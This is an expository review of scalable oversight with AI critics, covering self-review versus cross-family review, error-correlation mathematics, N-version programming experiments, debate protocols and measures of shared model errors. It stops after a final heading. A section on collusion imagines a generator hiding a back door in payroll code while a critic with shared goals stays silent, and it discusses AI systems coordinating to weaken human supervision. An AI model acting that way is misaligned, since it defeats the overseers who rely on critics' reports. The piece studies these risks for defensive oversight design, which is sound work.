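# AI critics trained on different data as a means of scalable oversight: theory and evidence from critique and debate research

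## What it means for one AI to check another

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check unaided. Many proposals give part of the checking to another AI model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns from a vast body of text and then produces text or code on request. One concern is that a checker trained on the same material as the system it checks may have learned the same mistakes. If so, a checker with different training should catch more of them. Whether it does, and by how much, must mostly be settled by measurement, and it is easy to measure this incorrectly.

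Suppose a company asks a model to write a payroll function that counts the working days in a month. The model's code counts the Mondays to Fridays and subtracts every public holiday. It passes its tests, which happen to use months whose holidays fall on weekdays. But when a holiday falls on a Saturday, the function subtracts a day it never counted, and everyone paid by the day loses a day's pay. A careful programmer with half an hour to spare would probably find the error, but the person approving the code may have forty other changes to review or may not know the programming language.

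Of the two usual definitions of scalable oversight, one stresses reviewers' lack of time and the other their lack of skill. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that reviewers will run short of time first, because the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm them long before the output exceeds expert understanding.

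There is decent evidence that human reviewers are short of time, at least in software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, so there is no sign of a sudden collapse in quality, though that measure would miss errors nobody has noticed yet. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Still, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations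 to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organizations, with results that include fatigue and skipped reviews. It cites one firm, StrongDM, that forbids human review in its instructions to coding agents.

### Roles and protocols

The model that wrote the payroll function is the *generator* (also called the solver, prover or policy). A *critic* is a model that looks for faults in the generator's output and describes them, such as "a holiday on a Saturday makes the count one day short". A *verifier* only labels the output correct or incorrect. The *judge*, a person or another model, reads the answer and any critiques and makes the final decision.

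It would be easy to treat critics and verifiers as interchangeable, but a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. A verifier might reject the payroll function over a leap-year problem that does not exist. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, scored models of 2024 and 2025 both on their verdicts and on whether they named the fault that human experts had found. On graduate-level science questions GPT-4o kept pace with Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini on verdicts, then fell behind them when it had to name the error. One set of programming tasks consisted entirely of arguments that reached the right verdict on a program while getting its actual errors wrong. The best model could explain what was the matter with such an argument in 40% of cases, against a human baseline of 26%. (The experts often disagreed with one another here, so part of the difficulty may lie in the task.)

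The word "debate" covers two very different protocols. In *judged debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing claims before a judge who decides which claim is right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as assessing the arguments instead of the underlying task. A judge who would never have found the Saturday problem alone might well follow an argument that points to a particular Saturday. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

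In *panel debate*, which papers call multi-agent debate, several models each write an answer, read one another's, and revise, usually with a vote at the end. The aim is a better answer from the group. No model is assigned to oppose another, and there is no less knowledgeable judge to inform. A panel doesn't necessarily include models with different training. Song (2026) observes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that such systems typically run on a single underlying model.

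Another protocol in this literature is the *prover-verifier game*, in which a capable but untrusted model has to write solutions that a weaker, trusted verifier can check.

### How different the critic is

"Another AI checked it" can mean almost anything from the same model rereading its own code to a rival company's system reading that code for the first time. Knowing that developers build a model in two stages helps place the cases in between. They first train a *base model* to predict text, much of it from the public web. They then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller body of examples and feedback to turn it into a usable assistant. The general term for this second stage is *post-training*.

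| Who reviews the payroll function | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, same conversation | Only the instruction: check instead of write | Everything the model learned, plus the conversation in which it wrote the code |
| The same model, new session | The conversation is gone | Everything the model learned |
| The same base model with different fine-tuning | Habits, standards, readiness to object | The original body of text and most of what the model learned from it |
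| Another model of the same family | Usually size, and ability with it | The developer, and much of the data and design |
| A model from another developer | Data, architecture, size and post-training, all at once | An unknown amount of training text |

The first two rows are both *self-review*, and the second is a type of self-review called *fresh-context review*. The last row is *cross-family review*. A family is a set of related models from one developer that share much of their design and training.

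Even opening a new session can change more than one thing. In Song's experiments the model reviewing in its original conversation could see the request that had produced the code, whereas the fresh-context reviewer received the code alone. A gap between the two could come from losing the conversation or from not knowing what the customer wanted. (A reviewer that never sees the payroll request does not know that anyone gets paid by the day.)

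The cleanest way to vary only the training is to fine-tune two copies of one base model differently. OpenAI's trained critics, which began as ordinary language models, are the best-known case of specialising a model for review. But any gap in the base model's training text carries over to both fine-tuned copies. Using a model from another developer may fill the gap, but it changes everything else too, sometimes including the surrounding software. Song's reviewer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had different system instructions as well as different training, and Song accepts that none of the comparisons isolates the effect of using a different model.

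A different developer doesn't guarantee different data either, as Song also points out. Developers draw on much of the same web text and sometimes train on one another's outputs, and models with different family names can be even more closely related. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares 37 models as generators and verifiers, sorted by family. Its "DeepSeek" family consists of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which are Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1. When an ordinary Qwen model checks one of them, the study counts this as a cross-family review, although both have Qwen ancestry. It also counts a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, so a raw Llama 3 model checking a Llama 3 assistant is "cross-family" too. That pair could sit as high as the third row of the table above. An average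 over the study's cross-family pairs therefore includes some fairly closely related models, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

### Two reasons a model might miss its own bug

If the generator reviews its payroll function and reports no problem, it may lack the knowledge to see one. For example, if the company's country moves a Sunday holiday to the following Monday and the model never learned that rule, it won't find the missing case by rereading the code. Alternatively, the model may have the knowledge but fail to use it, so that it would catch the Saturday error in a stranger's code but miss the same error in its own. One form of this is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources.

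If the generator makes a mistake because it lacks some knowledge, the critic has to know something the generator doesn't, and training the critic on different data could help. If the generator has the knowledge but didn't use it, a new session of the same model might be enough, because the model then sees the code as if somebody else had written it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a way to separate the two. He put an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right final answer. A model that corrects the user's error plainly has the knowledge. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the proportion of that ability which disappears when the error stands in the model's own reply:

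$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{same error from user})}$$

If a model corrects 60 out of 100 errors when they are in the user's message, but only 21 out of 100 when they are in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average over 14 openly available models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, which strongly suggests that the models did not simply lack the knowledge to correct themselves.

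These errors were planted, however, and the models were demonstrably able to fix them. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The rest are ambiguous, because a model that misses an error in both settings may lack the knowledge to catch it or may just not have noticed it. But missing knowledge could well be the larger part of the problem with real mistakes, in which case changing the session would not help much.

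There are two further reasons not to rely on the 64.5% figure. First, the models had not written the planted errors, so the experiment doesn't measure self-preference. Tsui claims only that it matters whose turn in the conversation contains the error. Second, the 14 models were ones that answer without reasoning at length first. Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning examples that almost never show anyone correcting a mistake, whereas training data produced by reasoning models contains many corrections. Newer models may well have a smaller blind spot.

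### What a fair comparison controls for

Now suppose a model from another developer reviews the payroll function and does find the Saturday bug. Before crediting the model's different training, a researcher has to control for the resources used by the extra review, the reviewer's ability, and the number of false alarms.

Cost comes in because two reviews tend to find more than one, whoever does them. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One fresh-context review by the same model matched 56 of the errors. One review by GPT-5.4 matched 64, of which 35 were the same, so the pair together covered 85. Comparing 85 with 56 would credit the new model with the benefit of looking twice. The right comparison is with two fresh-context reviews by Claude, which matched 64. The mixed pair still comes out well ahead. (Even so, Song equalised the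 number of reviews and not the computing they used, which the records do not show for most conditions.)

A difference in ability is harder to rule out. GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude did in two, so it may simply be the better reviewer on this material. When Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair 76, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. (The total is 145 because one session failed.) Song concludes that the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one, and suggests a design that varies the generator and the reviewer independently. That design could show whether GPT-5.4 finds more errors in all work, including its own, which would make it the stronger critic, or whether each model does relatively worse on its own work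 than on the other's, which would mean that the difference between them matters. In any case, Song's numbers are more useful as an illustration than as evidence, because this is a small single-author study and nobody can check the records of the Claude reviews against the raw output.

False alarms matter because a critic could catch every bug simply by flagging every line. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in model-written code, but that critics also invent problems. A critic trained on different data may also raise different kinds of false alarms. A keyword search attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from Song's outside reviewers to gaps or biases in the reviewer's own training, though Song did not validate that sorting. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer had flagged a tool or feature as non-existent.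 Looking up whether a tool exists takes time that the person checking was already short of.

Three standard measures keep track of both kinds of mistake. Say a program contains 10 bugs, and a critic reports 8 faults, 6 of them real. Its *precision*, the share of its reports that are right, is 6/8, or 75%. Its *recall*, the share of the bugs that it found, is 6/10, or 60%. A more excitable critic reports 40 faults, 9 of them real, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 22.5%. *F1* combines the two figures:

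$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The first critic scores 67% and the second 36%. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a critic can't get a high score just by filing many reports. It also gives missed bugs and false alarms equal weight, though a payroll department might consider one worse than the other.

Precision, recall and false positives can have different meanings for verifiers. Lu and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If a generator gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, precision is 54/66, or 82%, and recall is 54/60, or 90%. A false positive in their study is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. In Song's study, it is a complaint that matched none of the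 planted errors. Some of those complaints were probably justified, since the programs may contain bugs that nobody planted.

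## Why a differently trained critic might catch more errors, in theory

A second review is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. How many of these it catches depends on how often each reviewer misses errors and how much their missed errors overlap. Different training is supposed to reduce that overlap. Judged debate, an older proposal, relies instead on rewarding a critic for finding faults, and in theory it works even with two copies of the same model.

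### Two reviewers

Call the share of errors that one reviewer misses $m_1$ and the share that the other misses $m_2$. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss the same error at the rate $m_1 m_2$. If the misses are related, a correlation $r$ adds to that:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns, one per reviewer, with a 1 for each error that reviewer missed and a 0 for each one it caught. At $r=0$, knowing that one reviewer missed an error doesn't help you predict whether the other did. At $r=1$ they miss exactly the same errors, and a negative $r$ means that each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula isn't specific to AI. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use it for two programs running side by side, with the covariance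 in place of everything after the plus sign.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bugs get past both. If their misses have a correlation of $r=0.5$, the figure is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%. At $r=1$ it is 30%, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Now suppose the choice is between a second pass by the same reviewer, with $r=0.5$ between passes, and one pass by a different critic that misses 50% of bugs. The second pass leaves 19.5% of bugs undetected. The different critic leaves 0.15 + 0.229$r$, which is lower only if its own correlation with the first reviewer is below about 0.2. The threshold depends heavily on how good the critic is:

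| Share of bugs the different critic misses | It beats the second pass if its correlation is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.07 |

A critic that misses more than 65% of errors is worth using only if its misses are negatively correlated with the original reviewer's. A critic clearly better than the original reviewer wins at almost any correlation, so an outside reviewer's win is weak evidence that its mistakes were different. Littlewood and colleagues give the same warning about choosing two development methods for a pair of programs. The second method may fail in very different ways, but so often that using the better method twice would have been the right choice. Conversely, two mediocre methods whose failures overlap little can beat any pair that includes the best method.

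All this assumes that one reviewer's objection is enough to flag a bug, in which case false alarms also add up. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of the sound passages, together they flag 19% of them when their false alarms are independent, but only 10% when they coincide. So the low correlation that helps a pair catch more bugs may also lead it to raise more false alarms, which the judge has to separate from the real bugs.

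### Adding more reviewers

A panel can control false alarms by voting. If $K$ voters (an odd number) each get a case wrong with probability $m$, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P_K = \sum_{k>K/2}\binom{K}{k}m^k(1-m)^{K-k}$$

If voters err independently and each is wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 21.6% of the time with three voters and 16.3% with five. The majority's error rate tends to zero as the panel grows, provided that each voter's error rate, $m$, is below one half.

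When the voters' errors are correlated, the answer depends on how they come to share them. The simplest assumption is that on a fraction $r$ of cases the whole panel in effect casts a single vote, right or wrong, and on the remaining cases everyone errs independently. Any two voters then have correlation $r$, and the majority is wrong with probability

$$r\,m + (1-r)\,P_K$$

Adding voters shrinks only $P_K$. The term $r\,m$ stays however large the panel gets.

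| Voters, each wrong 30% of the time | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 19.0% | 23.2% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 7.4% | 15.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 6% | 15% |

Panels that average scores instead of voting have a similar limit. The average of $K$ equally noisy scores with correlation $r$ varies about as much as the average of $K/(1+(K-1)r)$ independent ones. At $r=0.5$, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent reviewers, five are equivalent to about 1.7, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

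The correlation between pairs of voters doesn't determine how accurate their majority vote is, though. Suppose voters A and B are both wrong on 15% of cases, A and C on another 15%, and B and C on another 15%, with everyone right on the rest. Each voter is wrong 30% of the time and the pairwise correlation is a modest 0.29, but the majority is wrong 45% of the time, more often than any single voter. Littlewood and colleagues note that, similarly, three versions of a program written by different methods can be less reliable under majority vote than three written by one method, or even than one program copied three times.

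Combining judges can improve accuracy much less than it would if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small open models judge answers as correct or incorrect, given the reference solution. The best single models were right about 89% of the time. Three independent judges of that quality would reach about 97% by majority vote, but the actual three-model votes, drawn from the five best judges, added 0.06 percentage points. The study doesn't report how the judges' errors correlate, and the five came from only two families (Phi and Qwen), so a more varied panel might have gained more.

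### The same idea in software

Decades earlier, software engineers had hoped to make systems more reliable by combining programs whose errors were independent. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. In a simpler variant, two versions run together and the system falls back to a safe state when they disagree. The Airbus A310 used two programs in this way for its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways did so for signalling around Gothenburg. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs should fail together once in a million.

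Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common test set would not remove common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

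Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the same individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs (calculated from the paper's test statistic), and the excess is about a hundred standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching was not the cause.

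Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

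Programs can also fail together without having the same fault. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that many joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, that the same inputs happened to trigger. So comparing the kinds of mistakes two programmers tend to make won't show how often their programs fail together. That requires running both programs on the same cases and counting the joint failures.

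The *Reply* was part of a bitter dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their opponents had never tested for independence, and that a NASA-led group using very similar methods to their opponents' had tested for it and also rejected it.

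Voting still greatly reduced the average failure rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they did not claim that it was useless. Their average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three, under majority vote, failed on about 4 in 100,000. However, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

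Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input $x$. Two authors who work entirely separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over a random input $X$, this comes to

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(X))$$

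The squared average is the probability that both authors would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, even authors who work completely separately fail together more often than they would under independence, because one author's failure suggests that the input was difficult.

The two reviewers in the earlier example, who each miss 30% of bugs, can make correlated errors even if neither influences the other. If half the bugs are easy, with a 10% chance that any reviewer misses one, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, then two separate reviewers both miss an easy bug 1% of the time and a hard bug 25% of the time. The average is 13%, compared with 9% if their errors were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.19. Rare, very hard inputs make this effect much larger. In a contrived example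 from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, about a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model all the authors draw on the same habits and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the methods differ. If method A makes inputs hard in the pattern $\theta_A$, and method B in the pattern $\theta_B$, then

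$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)\big)$$

Unlike the variance, the covariance can be zero or negative. In the bug example, suppose a second critic also misses 30% overall but finds the two groups equally hard. The pair then misses 9%, as if the two were independent. If the second critic instead finds the "easy" bugs hard and the "hard" ones easy, the pair misses only 5%.

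A mixed pair always does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs, AA and BB, because $(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2$ is never negative. But it can still do worse than the better unmixed pair, as in the manager's problem. Littlewood and Miller also show that if the methods are otherwise equally good and one working version is enough, spreading the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods is best. For example, with five versions and three methods, AABBC is better than AAABC.

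Their model is the closest the older literature comes to a theory of differently trained critics, if a critic's training takes the place of the method. It suggests that different training will help only with errors whose difficulty comes from the training. The payroll bug, in which a Sunday holiday moves to Monday, is hard for a critic that never learned the rule and may be trivial for another. If the request was vague about what counts as a working day, every critic may miss the error, whatever its training. The theory can't predict how the errors in real work divide between these two kinds. Littlewood and colleagues stress that nobody can estimate the difficulty patterns for a new system in advance, so the dependence between versions has to be measured. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in one data set, but the later review calls that case rather contrived.

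### The software experiments repeated with language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five AI coding tools running 23 different models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 passed the 200-test entry check. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

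Most of the failures came from two of the launch conditions, which concern the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the tools, but none of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the entry check ever failed. So a language model can avoid the mistake, although the experiment doesn't show whether Codex did so because of its models' training data, their size, or the software around them.

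Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. More than half of that 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two sound partners can outvote. The worst group of three failed 419 times, and within each of the three languages there were also 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Voting therefore removed failures confined to one program but left the mistake that programs shared. If two programs in a group use the wrong circle, they outvote a correct third program, whereas a critic that uses the right circle can at least point out the problem to a judge.

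In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report a broader study, with 12 models, 224 short programming problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, put the rest into groups of three and five, and measured how much voting improved the results, as a share of the improvement possible if the programs failed independently. Groups written by a single model achieved 27% of that improvement with three programs and 24% with five, while groups drawn from at least two models achieved 44% at both sizes. For all 12 models, adding programs from other models helped more than adding further programs from the same model, and changing the model had a far larger effect than changing the prompt.

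The lack of any gain from three to five is roughly what the panel formula predicts for correlated voters. Some of the shortfall is probably due to the Eckhardt–Lee effect, because the researchers' estimate of the improvement possible under independence treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard. The choice of partner also mattered a great deal. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, got 69% of the possible improvement in groups of five. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS-120B alone. The comparison swaps whole models, so it doesn't show that the training data made the difference. Most of the models are also well behind current ones.

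### Giving the critic a reason to look

The argument so far treats a critic as something that either notices a bug or doesn't, but training might also make a critic search harder. Judged debate is meant to do this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two models take turns making short statements and a judge picks the winner. Because one model's gain is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose the other's errors, even if the two are copies of the same model.

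The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one model claims that the payroll function is right for every month. Its opponent can reply, without explaining the whole program, "Try May 2027 in a country where 1 May is a public holiday." 1 May is a Saturday that year, so the right answer is 21 working days, but the function returns 20. The judge can check this with a calendar, without reading any code.

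Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge can do only a moderate amount of checking ("polynomial time", meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Alone, the judge can settle the problems in a class called P. Given a complete proof to check, the judge can settle those in NP, which is believed to be larger. By watching a debate between two perfect players, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes working out who wins many board games under best play, and most theorists believe it is much larger than NP.

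The proof turns a question into a game. Any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a statement of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that for every $z$ there is a $w$…", ending in a simple condition. The model that denies the statement picks $x$, the model that defends it picks $y$, and so on. The judge then checks the condition, and the defender wins if it holds. If the statement is true, the defender has a winning reply to every move; otherwise the opponent can force a win. With perfect players, the judge therefore needs to see only one of the enormous number of possible lines of play.

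The result rests on strong assumptions. The debaters have to play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and the training has to get them to that point. The judge must also make no mistakes in the final check. Human judges do make them, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite recent theoretical work in which systematic errors by the judge allow a dishonest debater to win. (The same work suggests a jury of different judges as a possible remedy, which brings back the question of how far the jurors' errors overlap.)

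Later theory has weakened the assumption about computing power. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version called doubly-efficient debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the honest debater in this version needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

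A more troublesome objection is the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. Suppose a model argues that a payroll system is correct because each of its 100 modules is correct. Its opponent has good reason to think something is wrong, since last month's totals don't add up, but doesn't know which module is at fault. The debate has to narrow to one module, so the opponent guesses. 99 times out of 100, the judge examines a correct module and decides against the honest side.

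The model making the argument doesn't need to be able to locate the flaw either, as long as the argument is so long that nobody can find the flaw without a lot of work. The judge can't reject every long argument that survives a challenge, because many true conclusions can only be supported by long arguments, and the judge couldn't tell those from the flawed ones.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way round this called *prover-estimator debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true, not find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim it thinks was estimated wrongly and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that claim, and the process repeats until it reaches something a person can check.

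In the payroll case, the estimator can assign each of the 100 modules a 99% probability of being correct, which is consistent with one being faulty. A prover that doesn't know which module is faulty has no error in these estimates to exploit, so it no longer gains an advantage from an argument whose flaw nobody, including the prover, can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

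The main condition is stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The payroll argument fails this condition badly. The system is certain to be correct if every module is, but if each module independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole system has only a 37% chance. An honest prover defending a faultless system would therefore have to find a more stable argument, perhaps one that reconciles the totals in several different ways. Nobody knows whether stable arguments exist for most of the things people would want to check.

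### A flaw that neither side can see

Suppose now that neither debater has learned that some holidays move from Sunday to Monday. Rewarding them for finding faults won't teach them the rule, so the debater defending the payroll function wins and the function goes into use. The PSPACE result avoids this problem by assuming perfect players, who overlook nothing. Real debates often use two copies of one model, which have the same gaps in their knowledge. Carro and colleagues, for example, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides.

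Rewards can still help a model catch mistakes it is able to correct but overlooks, like the ones Tsui planted, by making it search longer or treat the code with more suspicion, but they can't supply missing knowledge. Results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* hint at this limit. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

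Different training has the opposite weakness, because it may give a critic the knowledge needed to detect a flaw but no incentive to report it. A critic that has learned to be agreeable might approve the code even if its training covered the holiday rule. The two arguments therefore complement each other, and a developer could combine them by staging a debate between models from different families.

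### Would the models collude?

A critic might also notice a flaw and deliberately not report it. For example, a generator might hide a back door in a payroll system, and its critic might not report it because the two share goals. If the critic is another copy of the generator, it seems quite likely that whatever led the generator to hide the back door would also lead the critic to cooperate.

K. Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that we should not assume AI systems will collude, even very capable ones. Collusion is harder to sustain when the systems differ in their training, knowledge and goals, cannot communicate freely, and keep no memory of earlier dealings with each other. It also requires every system to take part. If ten critics examine the code and nine stay silent about a flaw, the tenth can still report it, especially if its developer has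 trained it to do so.

This argument also depends on how correlated the critics' decisions are. Suppose each of ten critics has a 90% chance of going along with the plot. All ten stay silent 35% of the time if they decide independently, but 90% of the time if they always decide alike. Models with different training may still have the same goals. Developers use similar methods to make their assistants helpful and agreeable, and a fault in a shared method could produce the same bad behavior in otherwise unrelated models.

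One reply to Drexler is that sufficiently capable systems would not need to communicate or resemble each other to collude, because each could work out by reasoning alone what the others would do and they could settle on a policy that suits them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to play AI systems off against each other, has argued along these lines. Others point out that systems with quite different goals might still share an interest in weaker human supervision. Drexler's defenders can answer that a shared interest is not enough to make a conspiracy work, particularly when any member can gain by betraying it. Drexler's conditions seem more relevant than Yudkowsky's for systems at or near the present level, since people still decide what the models remember and whom they can talk to. Those restrictions, however, depend on the software that enforces them.

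The scheme also needs a judge who can verify a report when only one critic disagrees with the rest. A critic rewarded for exposing others will sometimes report errors in correct code, and if the judge can't tell these false reports from honest ones, it will overlook the honest ones.

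## How often existing models make the same mistakes

Most large studies of how far models' errors overlap give many models the same multiple-choice exam and compare their wrong answers. This is the easiest way to measure overlap, and public leaderboards already hold the answers of hundreds of models. The studies find that models share far more errors than they would if they erred independently, even when they come from rival developers. It is less clear how well this finding applies to review, since answering multiple-choice questions is not much like checking code.

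### Agreement beyond chance

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so a measure of similarity has to correct for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) do this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

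Two models could each answer 70 out of 100 four-option questions correctly, with both right on 60, exactly one right on 20, and both wrong on 20. If they choose the same wrong option on 12 of the questions they both get wrong, they give the same answer to 60 + 12 = 72 questions, and their observed agreement is 0.72.

Two unrelated models of this accuracy would both be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. If they spread their wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, they would match on a third of that 9%. Their chance agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. CAPA is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

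$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not just its final choice. If one model gives option A 80% and B 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. For $N$ questions, with $n_x$ options on question $x$,

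$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{n_x - 1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option.

An older measure, error consistency, does not depend on which wrong option a model chose. In the example it is 0.52 whether the models chose the same wrong option on all 20 questions they both missed or on none. CAPA would be 0.58 if they matched on all 20 and 0.17 if they matched on none. It stays above zero in the second case because the models still fail on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Matching wrong answers are worse for oversight, because a checker that reaches a different wrong answer will at least disagree with the generator, which may prompt a judge to look more closely.

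### The same wrong answer

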